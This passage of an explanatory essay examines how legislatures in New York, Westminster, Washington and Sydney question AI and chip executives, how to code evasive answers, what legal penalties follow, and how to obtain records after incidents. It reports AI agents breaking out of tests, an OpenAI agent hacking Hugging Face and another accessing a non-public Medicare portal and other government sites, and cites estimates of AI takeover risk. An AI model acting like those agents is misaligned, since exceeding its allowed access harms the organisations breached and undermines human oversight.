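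Harding had asked the Lords' witnesses whether liability should fall on the model developer, the application developer, or both. Sherman said that there was responsibility "at every level of the chain", and Larter agreed. By Bull's test they had answered, because they picked one of the options, but their answer did not show who would compensate a victim. A question about a concrete case might have drawn a more useful answer in either city. For example, if an agent wipes a hospital's records while acting outside its instructions, does the company's standard contract leave the hospital to bear the loss? The company can answer that, because its lawyers know what the contract provides.

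### Was "I don't know" an evasion?

The New York exchange that attracted the most attention began when Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take* (2026) has the fullest version of Dwyer's reply. She said she didn't know, and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of it. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

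The other three gave no number either. ABC Color reports that Graham described four years of work on measuring risks and said Anthropic publishes estimates of how likely some particular threats are, so his answer was partial. Friend refused on the grounds that there was no rigorous scientific basis for precise probabilities of some catastrophes. Cahill said he didn't want to be imprecise. Menin then said she would take this to mean that no company could quantify the risk. That was good practice because it put the non-answer on the record and gave the witnesses a chance to correct her.

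The CLARITY scheme classifies a claim of ignorance as a clear non-reply, whether or not the claim is true. The label therefore shows that Menin did not get the number she asked for, but not whether Dwyer was hiding one.

There is a good case that she was being candid. People who are willing to give numbers disagree widely. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports from the same hearing that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10%. These are informed guesses about three different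 events, and Menin's "catastrophic scenario" could have meant any of them. A figure from a policy officer would have been another guess, but the oath would have given it more authority. Dwyer also gave a reason why the figure shouldn't affect the decision: if 1% is already intolerable, it makes no difference that the true figure might be 20%.

However, an estimate would have been enough. People estimate the chances of wars and recessions without a rigorous basis, and Amodei did the same for AI in 2025 when he said one in four. Any number would have hurt OpenAI, since a high one would have made it look reckless and a low one complacent. Bavelas would expect equivocation in that position. Believing "It doesn't matter" is also convenient for a company that would rather not discuss the number.

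Dwyer's own standard makes the question harder to dismiss. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, then OpenAI needs grounds for thinking that its current training carries a risk below 1%. Somebody who doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 20% lacks those grounds. Dwyer might have replied that the overall risk comes from the whole industry, including rivals and future systems, while her standard applied to each model that OpenAI trains. That would be a fair distinction, but Menin could then have asked about the model OpenAI was training that week.

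The first part of the answer seems candid and the second part evasive. Dwyer very likely had no figure she could defend, but she used the lack of a number as a reason to drop the subject, when she could have described what OpenAI does know. Menin might have found out more by asking whether anyone at OpenAI had ever written down an estimate of the chance of losing control of a model, and if so, when and for whom. Dwyer could not have called that unknowable, and if she didn't know the answer herself, a colleague could have provided it within a week.

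### Westminster, 13 October 2026

Eight days later a Commons select committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, asked the same four companies whether AI safety rules should be mandatory. Their replies, which Infobae reported in Spanish, differed noticeably in quality. Liam Booth-Smith, head of European policy at Anthropic, said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon, his counterpart at OpenAI, said some elements should be, starting with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan. Duff Gordon's answer was direct but qualified, and it was useful because he named the element he would accept first.

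Larter and Sherman, the witnesses for Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026, had both appeared before the Lords in 2023, when Larter worked for Microsoft. Asked directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Larter said that his company's priority was to work on standards. This was a deflection, because standards can be voluntary or compulsory. In 2023 he had told the Lords that the most capable models needed "a licensing regime". Google DeepMind is not bound by Microsoft's position, but a member who had read the earlier transcript could have asked him which company was right.

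Sherman welcomed that Britain had not been starting from a blank page, because it already had regulators for particular sectors. He had told the Lords almost the same thing three years earlier: "we are not operating in a blank space here". Taken alone, the remark may be an implicit no, meaning that existing regulators are enough, or it may be a way to avoid saying no. The committee could have settled the matter by asking, "So you oppose a new law?"

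The MPs also asked what the companies would do if the intelligence services or Britain's AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw the model if an agency brought convincing evidence. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would look into such a warning immediately and, if it controlled the model, could halt training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Both pointed out that other companies sometimes run their models, in which case the developer may not be able to switch them off.

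These answers are much better than the one Stowell got in 2023. Both witnesses named the situation in which recall might fail, which Sherman had not done. But Duff Gordon seems to have described what OpenAI could do without promising to do it, and Booth-Smith left open who would decide whether the evidence was convincing. A follow-up question might have been whether Anthropic would suspend the model while it argued with the agency.

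The word "safe" had the same weakness. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Booth-Smith told the committee that "for our deployed models, we think they are safe", and Duff Gordon said OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra showed that it "takes safety really seriously". Duff Gordon's example was at least a specific event that outsiders could investigate. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee's later report found that developers had said they would not release unsafe models, but that each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it. The four witnesses could therefore mean different things by the same promise.

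### Checking the judgement with a second coder

People who judge a reply to be a non-answer are seldom neutral. Infobae reports that Byrne told Wired he had wanted the hearing to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. That is a legitimate aim for a politician, but it gives him a reason to judge replies evasive. If a committee or campaign group wants to publish a count of non-answers, at least two people should classify the replies separately, using the same written definitions, and compare their results before discussing them.

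Suppose two coders each read 20 replies, and each marks ten as answers and ten as non-answers. They agree on 16:

| | Coder B: answer | Coder B: non-answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: answer** | 8 | 2 |
| **Coder A: non-answer** | 2 | 8 |

Agreement of 16 out of 20, or 0.8, sounds impressive, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for that. The chance that both coders would pick "answer" at random is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that both would pick "non-answer" is also 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

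κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when coders put nearly all the replies in one category, because two coders who both assume that companies always dodge will agree often, whether or not they can tell an answer from a non-answer. If each coder had marked 18 of the 20 replies as non-answers and they had still agreed on 16, chance agreement would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa would have been slightly below zero.

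A kappa of 0.6 is roughly what specialists achieve. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP*, the people who labelled CLARITY reached 0.64 on the three broad groups and 0.48 on the nine detailed labels, measured with a version of kappa for more than two coders. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) also notes that the annotators visibly disagreed about the detailed labels. A committee should therefore be more confident that a witness failed to give a clear reply than about whether he deflected or dodged. With only twenty replies, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. The coders should discuss the four replies on which they disagreed, since these often reveal a vague definition, but report the kappa from before the discussion.

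A committee would want to test software against human coders before using it to replace the second coder. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation* reports that ChatGPT-3.5 was 56% accurate on CLARITY's three groups and found only 27% of the clear non-replies. ChatGPT-3.5 was an old model by 2026, and newer ones may do far better.

Coders also need the full transcript, because press reports leave things out. PC Gamer covered the 2023 recall question and correctly noted that Sherman hadn't answered it directly. It also reported that Larter "did not respond at all", while noting that the session was short of time. In the transcript, the chair says she is conscious of the time and asks whether she can move on unless Larter has something exciting and different to add. He replies, "Please." A coder working from the article would probably have recorded a non-answer from Microsoft, although the chair had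 excused its witness from answering. The accounts of New York and Westminster above come from press reports, several of them in translation, and a video or transcript could change some of the classifications.

### What the questioners believed

Questioners can also be confused, which a count of witnesses' evasive replies would miss. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She marked passages of one to six lines in 15 hours of testimony, grouped them into themes and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared.

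She found three beliefs that, in her view, made strict regulation look impossible or unpatriotic before anybody had argued about it. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second was that its development is inevitable. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building technology that embodies American values and that the United States must stay ahead of China.

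Leach observes that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. If a chair states a company's hopes as facts, the company's witnesses don't have to defend them, and every later question about risk starts from the assumption that there are large benefits to lose.

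Some of her other evidence is weaker. She suggests that senators took up the industry's belief in inevitability, and quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the genie was out of the bottle and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from him. Senator Dick Durbin, another of her examples, did attribute the benefits he listed, saying that he had "heard of" them. Leach, a critic of the industry, was also the only coder, and a second coder who thought better of AI companies might have found different themes. She chose examples she considered representative and did not count how often each belief came up. Her totals don't match either, with 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another. What she calls misunderstandings are partly political opinions she disagrees with.

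Even so, her account of inevitability identifies a real mistake in questioning. At the second hearing Blumenthal, the chair, said of the experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." After he conceded that, no witness had to explain what a pause would require or which companies would refuse one. Amodei, a witness that day, was himself asking Congress for a temporary halt by November 2026.

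## What can follow a refusal, a false statement or an evasive answer

Suppose a senator asks the head of a frontier developer whether any of its models broke out of a test in April, and the executive knows that one did. If she refuses to answer, Congress may hold her in contempt. If she says no, she has probably committed a crime. If she replies only that the company found a break-out in July and reported it within days, her answer is true but evasive, and in the United States it is usually not punishable. Most of the unsatisfactory replies in New York and London were evasive in this way, so the heaviest penalties don't apply to them.

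### Refusing to answer

Congress can respond to a refusal with criminal, civil or inherent contempt. In a criminal case, the full House or Senate votes to send the matter to the US attorney in Washington, who in practice decides whether to prosecute. A conviction punishes the witness but doesn't produce the answer. In a civil case, the chamber asks a judge to order the witness to comply, and the judge can fine or detain a witness who still refuses until they do. Under inherent contempt, the chamber arrests and tries the witness itself, without a prosecutor. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1935, after the Senate sentenced a lawyer to ten days in jail over destroyed papers. Neither chamber has used it since, and in July 2024 the House narrowly rejected a proposal to revive it by fining Attorney General Merrick Garland daily.

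| What the witness does | American law | Maximum penalty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defies a subpoena or refuses a relevant question | Criminal contempt (2 U.S.C. § 192) | 12 months and $100,000 | Full chamber, then prosecutors |
| The same | Civil enforcement | Fines or detention until the witness complies | Chamber, then a judge |
| The same | Inherent contempt | Detention, in the House no longer than the session | Full chamber |
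| Lies to a committee's investigation, sworn or not | False statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001) | 5 years and $250,000 | Prosecutors |
| Lies under oath | Perjury (18 U.S.C. § 1621) | 5 years and $250,000 | Prosecutors |
| Corruptly obstructs an inquiry | Obstruction (18 U.S.C. § 1505) | 5 years and $250,000 | Prosecutors |
| Answers truthfully but evasively | Usually none | None | The committee |

The criminal contempt statute covers only people whom Congress has summoned. An executive who testifies by invitation can therefore decline a question with little legal risk, and the committee would have to issue a subpoena and ask again.

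Criminal contempt also depends on who runs the Justice Department, so an AI executive on good terms with a president might reasonably expect never to be prosecuted. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, defied a House subpoena in 2021. The House voted to hold him in contempt that October and a jury convicted him the following July, which is about as fast as the procedure gets. He served four months in prison and never testified. After Trump returned to office, his Justice Department asked a court to dismiss the case, according to Roll Call's *US moves to wipe out Stephen Bannon contempt of Congress case* (2026). The department had already stopped defending the conviction of Peter Navarro, another Trump adviser. The Supreme Court then threw out the ruling that had upheld Bannon's conviction. In August the trial judge refused, for now, to erase the conviction itself because prosecutors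 had not properly explained their motives, as Boston 25 News' *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026) reports.

Civil enforcement has worked better against a company. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to go to court over documents it wanted from Backpage, a classified-advertising website, and in August a judge ordered the chief executive to hand them over. He refused to answer questions at a hearing the next January, but the senators already had the documents and could publish their findings without his testimony.

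The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to incriminate themselves, in Congress as in court. It doesn't protect companies, so a developer can't use it to withhold its own records. A committee can compel an individual to testify with a two-thirds vote and a court order, but prosecutors then can't use the testimony against the witness. This immunity can ruin a later trial. A court overturned the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunised testimony might have influenced the witnesses against him.

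Committees generally claim the power to decide whether to accept a claim of lawyer–client confidentiality. Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements give a subpoenaed witness no right to refuse to answer, though a committee can agree to hear such answers in private. Questions must also be relevant to the committee's inquiry. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. A chair investigating AI incidents should therefore state the subject at the start and explain how a question relates to it if a witness objects.

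### The head of Steward Health Care

Ralph de la Torre ran Steward, a hospital chain that went bankrupt in May 2024. The Senate's health committee subpoenaed him in July, and he failed to appear at its hearing on 12 September. The committee voted unanimously for civil and criminal contempt, and on 25 September the full Senate approved the criminal referral, its first in more than fifty years.

The Senate took only about two months to go from subpoena to contempt. De la Torre left the company within days and sued the senators, arguing that they were punishing him for invoking the Fifth Amendment. But a witness normally has to appear and claim the privilege question by question. On 31 July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the committee's finding and called his arguments "wholly meritless" (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Ex-Steward CEO's Contempt Charge*).

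The senators won, but only 22 months after the vote, when the Congress that had subpoenaed him no longer existed. The court upheld a finding of contempt, which is not a conviction. The Justice Department could choose to charge him, but there is no sign that it has. His resignation was the quickest consequence, although he might have resigned anyway because his company was bankrupt. If a frontier developer's chief executive resisted for as long, the models in question would probably be obsolete before anybody testified about them.

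### Lying, and answers that are true but misleading

Perjury requires an oath, but the false-statement statute does not, so a company can also commit a crime by giving a false written reply to a committee investigation. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to giving two committees a false written statement. For both offences, prosecutors must prove that the statement mattered to the inquiry and that the speaker knew it was false. A perjury case can also fail on procedural grounds. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for lying to a House committee because prosecutors had not proved that enough members were present at the time.

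The leading case on evasion began with a bankruptcy hearing in 1966. A lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had one, Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but he had personally held an account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

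In *Bronston v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. He had not answered the question, and a listener would naturally have inferred that he had never had an account of his own. But perjury means stating something the witness doesn't believe to be true, and he had not done that. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that it was the questioner's responsibility to notice the evasion and ask another question to "bring the witness back to the mark". He also worried that honest witnesses would be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them over what an answer implied.

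The executive in the April break-out example is in Bronston's position. If the senator moves on, the misleading impression remains. If he asks, "Did it also happen in April?", she can no longer mislead him safely and has to tell the truth, lie or refuse.

Some evasive answers can still be prosecuted despite *Bronston*. "I do not recall" is a false statement if the witness does recall, though prosecutors need evidence that the witness remembered, such as an email about the event from the night before the testimony. The obstruction statute may also reach further than perjury, because since 1996 Congress has defined acting "corruptly" to include making a misleading statement with an improper purpose. But prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, and courts have been reluctant to read false-statement laws broadly. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a ban on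 false statements to bank regulators did not cover statements that were misleading but true.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 lets either house of Parliament imprison someone for up to six months, or fine an individual up to A$5,000 or a company up to A$25,000, for conduct that improperly interferes with the house's work or is intended or likely to do so. Under the Senate's rules, a witness may be in contempt for refusing to answer a relevant question without a reasonable excuse, or for giving evidence the witness knows to be "false or misleading in a material particular". As worded, the rule on misleading evidence covers Bronston's answer. The Act also stops courts from using what witnesses tell Parliament against them, so senators have more freedom than members of Congress to insist on an answer that might incriminate the witness.

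Neither house of the Australian Parliament has jailed anybody since 1955, and a A$25,000 fine would be trivial for a large AI company. Senators do still threaten witnesses with prison. In April 2024 Nick McKim asked Brad Banducci, then chief executive of the supermarket group Woolworths, for its return on equity. Banducci kept talking about a different measure, and McKim warned him that contempt could mean six months in prison. The exchange made national news, but the Senate did not find Banducci in contempt.

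The House of Commons claims similar powers over outsiders, but it last fined anyone in 1666 and has not imprisoned an outsider since the nineteenth century. Nobody knows whether a modern court would let it do either. In 2016 it admonished two former News of the World employees for misleading a committee about phone hacking. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings for refusing to give evidence about the Vote Leave campaign, which he had directed. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Lying under oath to a committee is perjury in Britain too, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

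In 2021 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making it a criminal offence to defy a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse, with a court deciding on guilt and punishment. It kept to the proposal in 2022, but no such law followed. Critics object that judges would have to examine how a committee had behaved, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 was meant to prevent. That worry looks overstated, because Australian courts have been able to review the grounds their parliament states for imprisoning someone since 1987. A British statute would mainly help with witnesses who stay away, and would do little about those who attend but say nothing useful.

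### Nvidia

Jensen Huang's appearances before Congress in December 2026 show what can happen to an evasive witness without any prosecution. Nvidia makes the chips on which many frontier models run but is not itself a frontier developer, and the committees were investigating exports to China, not model safety. Much of their interest was in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect Megaspeed of sending the chips on to China, which it denies. Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The committees wanted to know whether she had gained access to Nvidia's information or influenced its decisions.

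House chairs first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November, and he resigned as chief executive a week later. On 12 November three chairs asked him to attend an interview on 1 December and gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to accept in writing "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, received the same deadline for an interview on 2 December. One of the chairs, Brian Mast, said on the day of the letters that Huang had already agreed to testify, so the threat may have done more to fix the date than to secure his agreement. The process was still faster than the House Foreign Affairs Committee's earlier effort to interview Jen Psaki, President Biden's former press secretary, about the withdrawal from Afghanistan. That took nine months and a subpoena threat, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul Releases Transcribed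 Interview with Jen Psaki*.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 22 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened. Nine days later, the leaders of two House committees interviewed him for nearly 12 hours. They published the transcript on 4 December and reported that he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) repeats this count. Together, the two phrases average about one per page of the transcript, which CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* lists as 253 pages long.

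Some of these gaps concerned important matters. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026) reports that Huang said he routinely deleted messages but couldn't recall whether he had deleted those with the president. He also said he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he didn't know why.

The total of 260 is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a count of phrases, so a witness who is asked the same question four times can add four to it. "I don't know" may also be the honest answer to a question about somebody else's business. The committees didn't give the total number of questions, and the chairs who published the count were already angry with Huang. A lawyer would also have told him not to guess, since a wrong guess could look like a false statement. Two people classifying the replies separately,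 using the method described earlier, could settle how many were real non-answers to questions a chief executive should be able to answer.

The stronger evidence came from Teter the next day. Mast said the committees asked Teter almost all the same questions and that he knew the answers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said Teter had made the decision about the no-sell list. Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry* reports that Huang had told the committees Teter was in charge of export compliance, and that Teter said he was not. Teter also told them that Alice Huang had asked for a job at Nvidia, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned.

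Lawmakers called this a contradiction, while Nvidia said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's. Both descriptions could be partly right. A general counsel ought to know more about a no-sell list than a chief executive with 60 direct reports. Each man could sincerely have believed that the other ran compliance, which would be alarming about the company but would not mean that either had lied. Leaving out the job request was not a false statement unless somebody had asked a question that called for it. The comparison shows that somebody at Nvidia knew most of what the committees wanted to know, so Huang's ignorance didn't have to be the company's final answer.

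The committees later heard about a possible attempt to influence a witness. According to Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had told Teter to be "thoughtful" in his testimony, which Meeks believed was an effort to influence what Teter said. The word alone is very weak evidence of pressure, but pressuring a witness can be a crime in itself.

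### The public hearing and what followed

On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for more than three hours. By then senators knew what Teter had said, and Huang confirmed the job request. On the Tuesday he had said only that he had "seen reports" of chip smuggling, but on the Thursday he acknowledged that Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. He still said he had no proof against Megaspeed.

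Republicans were as harsh as Democrats. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and suggested subpoenaing Nvidia's board, according to Daily Sabah. Jim Banks of Indiana held up a letter in which he and Elizabeth Warren had warned Huang about national-security risks a year earlier. The letter had not compelled any action at the time, but it made it hard for Huang to claim that he had not been warned. Warren, who is due to chair the committee from January, said Huang should be prosecuted if he had committed crimes, including in that day's testimony.

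The committee also approved a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department approves chip exports. It would take effect if he missed his hearing on 17 December. Thom Tillis, the Republican who proposed it, presented it as a precaution to hold Lutnick to his promise to come, according to WHDH. Nobody audibly objected, even though a Republican majority was threatening to subpoena a member of a Republican president's cabinet. A conditional subpoena would also work well for AI companies, because if a witness fails to appear, as SpaceXAI's did in New York, the committee doesn't have to spend weeks arranging another vote.

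The share price is a poor measure of the punishment. Nvidia was down less than 0.5% as the Senate hearing ended. It fell 7.81% the next day, to $138.81, but AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls* notes that this followed a press report that the company's quarterly filing would be late, and came on a bad day for chip stocks generally. The shares had lost nearly half their value between 6 October and 20 November, when investors were also worried about returns on AI spending. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Lost $2.75T in 45 Days, Then Shares Surged 31%* (2026) reports that they then rose 31% in a day on the news that Huang was coming back. Even after the fall on 4 December, they stood about a tenth above their price before his return, so investors apparently wanted him in charge regardless of what Congress thought of him.

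Nvidia's notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission on the evening of 4 December is a better sign of change. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses* reports that the company admitted "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, partly because senior managers had set the wrong tone and failed to report relationships as policy required. The company told investors to stop relying on its earlier assurances about those controls. The German-language *Nvidia Aktie* (2026) reports that, following the congressional hearings, the company is also re-examining its past disclosures. Nvidia has created a post of chief compliance officer and begun requiring customers to use software that tracks chips.

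Congress was only partly responsible for these results. The board's investigation began on 8 November, before any testimony, and the Justice Department had sent the company its own subpoenas, some of them months earlier. The administration also took away Huang's government security clearance after he resigned. But the company itself linked the review of its disclosures to the hearings, and Huang's testimony about smuggling became more definite within two days of the private interview.

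He also kept his job. The president wanted him back, the board had voted unanimously for him, and no committee could remove him. A frontier developer's chief executive might be equally secure and would probably face less anger, since few AI safety questions involve a suspected foreign agent. The case shows roughly how much pressure informal consequences can create when both parties, a board and securities regulators all pay attention, which is rare.

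### What a committee can do about an evasive answer

The easiest response is to repeat the question and narrow it. House members asked Huang whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices. "I do not believe so," he said. They then asked whether he had ever fallen asleep in a room with her while the devices were there, and he said he believed that had happened in Shanghai in 2024. The narrower question asked about an event rather than his opinion about access. One questioner also asked whether he had a memory disorder, which gave him nothing useful to answer.

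If the witness still doesn't know, the chair can demand a written reply from the company by a set date. The company can check its emails and logs and ask other staff, so the chair should also ask what it searched and who approved the answer. Two weeks is enough for most factual questions. A false reply may be a crime, and journalists can easily report a missed deadline.

A committee can then publish what is missing. The House committees released Huang's transcript three days after the interview, which let outsiders check the chairs' description of it. A short list of the important questions would have been more useful than a count of phrases. For each question, it could give the reply, any document or testimony that conflicts with the reply, and the company's response. Some of those replies will have innocent explanations, and it is better to learn that before accusing anyone.

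Recalling a witness works best when the committee has learned something since the first appearance. The House heard Huang before Teter, so its members couldn't test the chief executive's memory against the lawyer's account. The Senate could do so two days later. That is another reason to hear engineers and lawyers before the chief executive. Meeks, who is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee in January, has promised public hearings, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*, so Huang may yet have to explain the gaps.

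Referring the matter to prosecutors makes sense only if the committee can identify a particular false statement and has evidence that the witness knew it was false. A referral has no legal force, and one based on general evasiveness will face the rule in *Bronston* that an evasive but literally true answer is not perjury. A referral can still matter if the current administration ignores it, because the usual time limit for these federal crimes is five years. If a witness testified in December 2026, prosecutors under the next president could bring charges until December 2031, unless the witness had been pardoned.

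Finally, legislators can change the law. If nobody at a company can say who is responsible for compliance, a statute can require it to name somebody. If executives can't say how many times their models have escaped from tests, a statute can require them to record and report each escape or be fined. Mast and Moolenaar responded to Huang's interview by urging Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. Legislation takes much longer than a follow-up question, but it applies to every company and doesn't depend on one witness's memory.

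### Would harsher penalties silence witnesses?

If legislators responded to 12 hours of "I do not recall" with longer prison terms or a new offence of evasion, lawyers might tell their clients to say even less. Witnesses say "I do not recall" partly because of the existing penalties, since it is much harder to disprove than a date or a number. If misleading answers became crimes as well, a careful lawyer would advise an executive to plead the Fifth Amendment and an engineer to decline the invitation. Chief Justice Burger had a similar worry in *Bronston v. United States*.

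The penalties can't explain everything about Nvidia, though. Huang and Teter faced the same laws in the same week, and Teter talked for hours. Teter had less to fear personally and knew the subject better, which greatly weakens the comparison, but it suggests that the choice of witness and the witness's own exposure matter as much as the maximum sentence. A longer sentence might not deter much either. Research on ordinary crime, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in 2013, finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Five years would already frighten an executive who expected to be prosecuted, but few have had reason to expect it.

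The objection is much weaker against penalties for failing to appear or withholding records. A witness who ignores a subpoena is already silent, and a company has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Faster civil enforcement, with daily fines until the company complies, would press the company for the information without making an engineer afraid to describe a failed test.

Congress could also make it safer to correct an answer. In federal courts, a witness who promptly admits to a false statement can sometimes avoid prosecution, but that defence doesn't cover testimony before Congress. If it did, an executive who had said something false would have a reason to correct it quickly, before an engineer came forward or a document came to light.

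## Obtaining the facts after an incident

When an AI agent breaks out of a test, the developer's records are a better source than its executives, who may not know how it happened. The developer will usually have logs of what the agent did, the alerts that reached its security team, and messages in which staff discussed whether to stop. Nearly all of these records belong to the company, which can choose how much to disclose unless someone has the power to demand them.

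Investigators mostly want to establish four dates: when the incident began, when anyone at the company first saw a sign of it, when the company understood what it had seen, and when it told the victims. A company that measures its response time only from the day it understood the incident can make a slow response look prompt.

### Ways to get the records

Any legislator can send a company a letter with questions, but the company may ignore it or reply with links to its own blog. A document demand is for the records themselves, such as every message about a particular alert, which leaves the company less room to summarise. The company can refuse the demand too, unless a subpoena backs it.

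Attorneys general and regulators can often issue an investigative subpoena before anyone has filed a lawsuit. In California the attorney general only has to show that the demand is relevant to an inquiry the office may lawfully make, not that the company broke the law. If the company doesn't comply, a judge can order it to, and can punish it for contempt if it still refuses.

The developer has less control over records that others hold, such as the logs of a company that an agent breaks into. Investigators at Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, recovered records of about 17,600 actions by an agent running on OpenAI's models between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Government agencies also keep the emails they receive. A journalist can use freedom-of-information laws to ask an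 agency for whatever the developer sent it, but not to get the developer's own logs, because these laws don't apply to private companies. The agency may black out trade secrets, and requests often take months. Members of a parliament can sometimes get the same papers sooner by asking a minister to table them (publish them through the chamber).

None of these methods will recover a log that the company has deleted. In August 2026, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. This was sensible because companies routinely delete old data, and a company that destroys records after such a warning will find it hard to claim it did so by accident.

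### The Australian government websites

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the access for weeks.

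| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber-security officials learn of it | 92 |
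| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney | 109 |
| 23 November | A minister tables the government's emails | 157 |

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the tabled documents. The agent got in on 18 June, US time. The gap between then and the email was 83 days on either country's calendar, but counting from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email gives 84.

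Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, attended the hearing on 6 October in Sam Altman's place and began by apologising. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. This was probably his most important admission, because a committee cannot demand records of an incident it does not know about.

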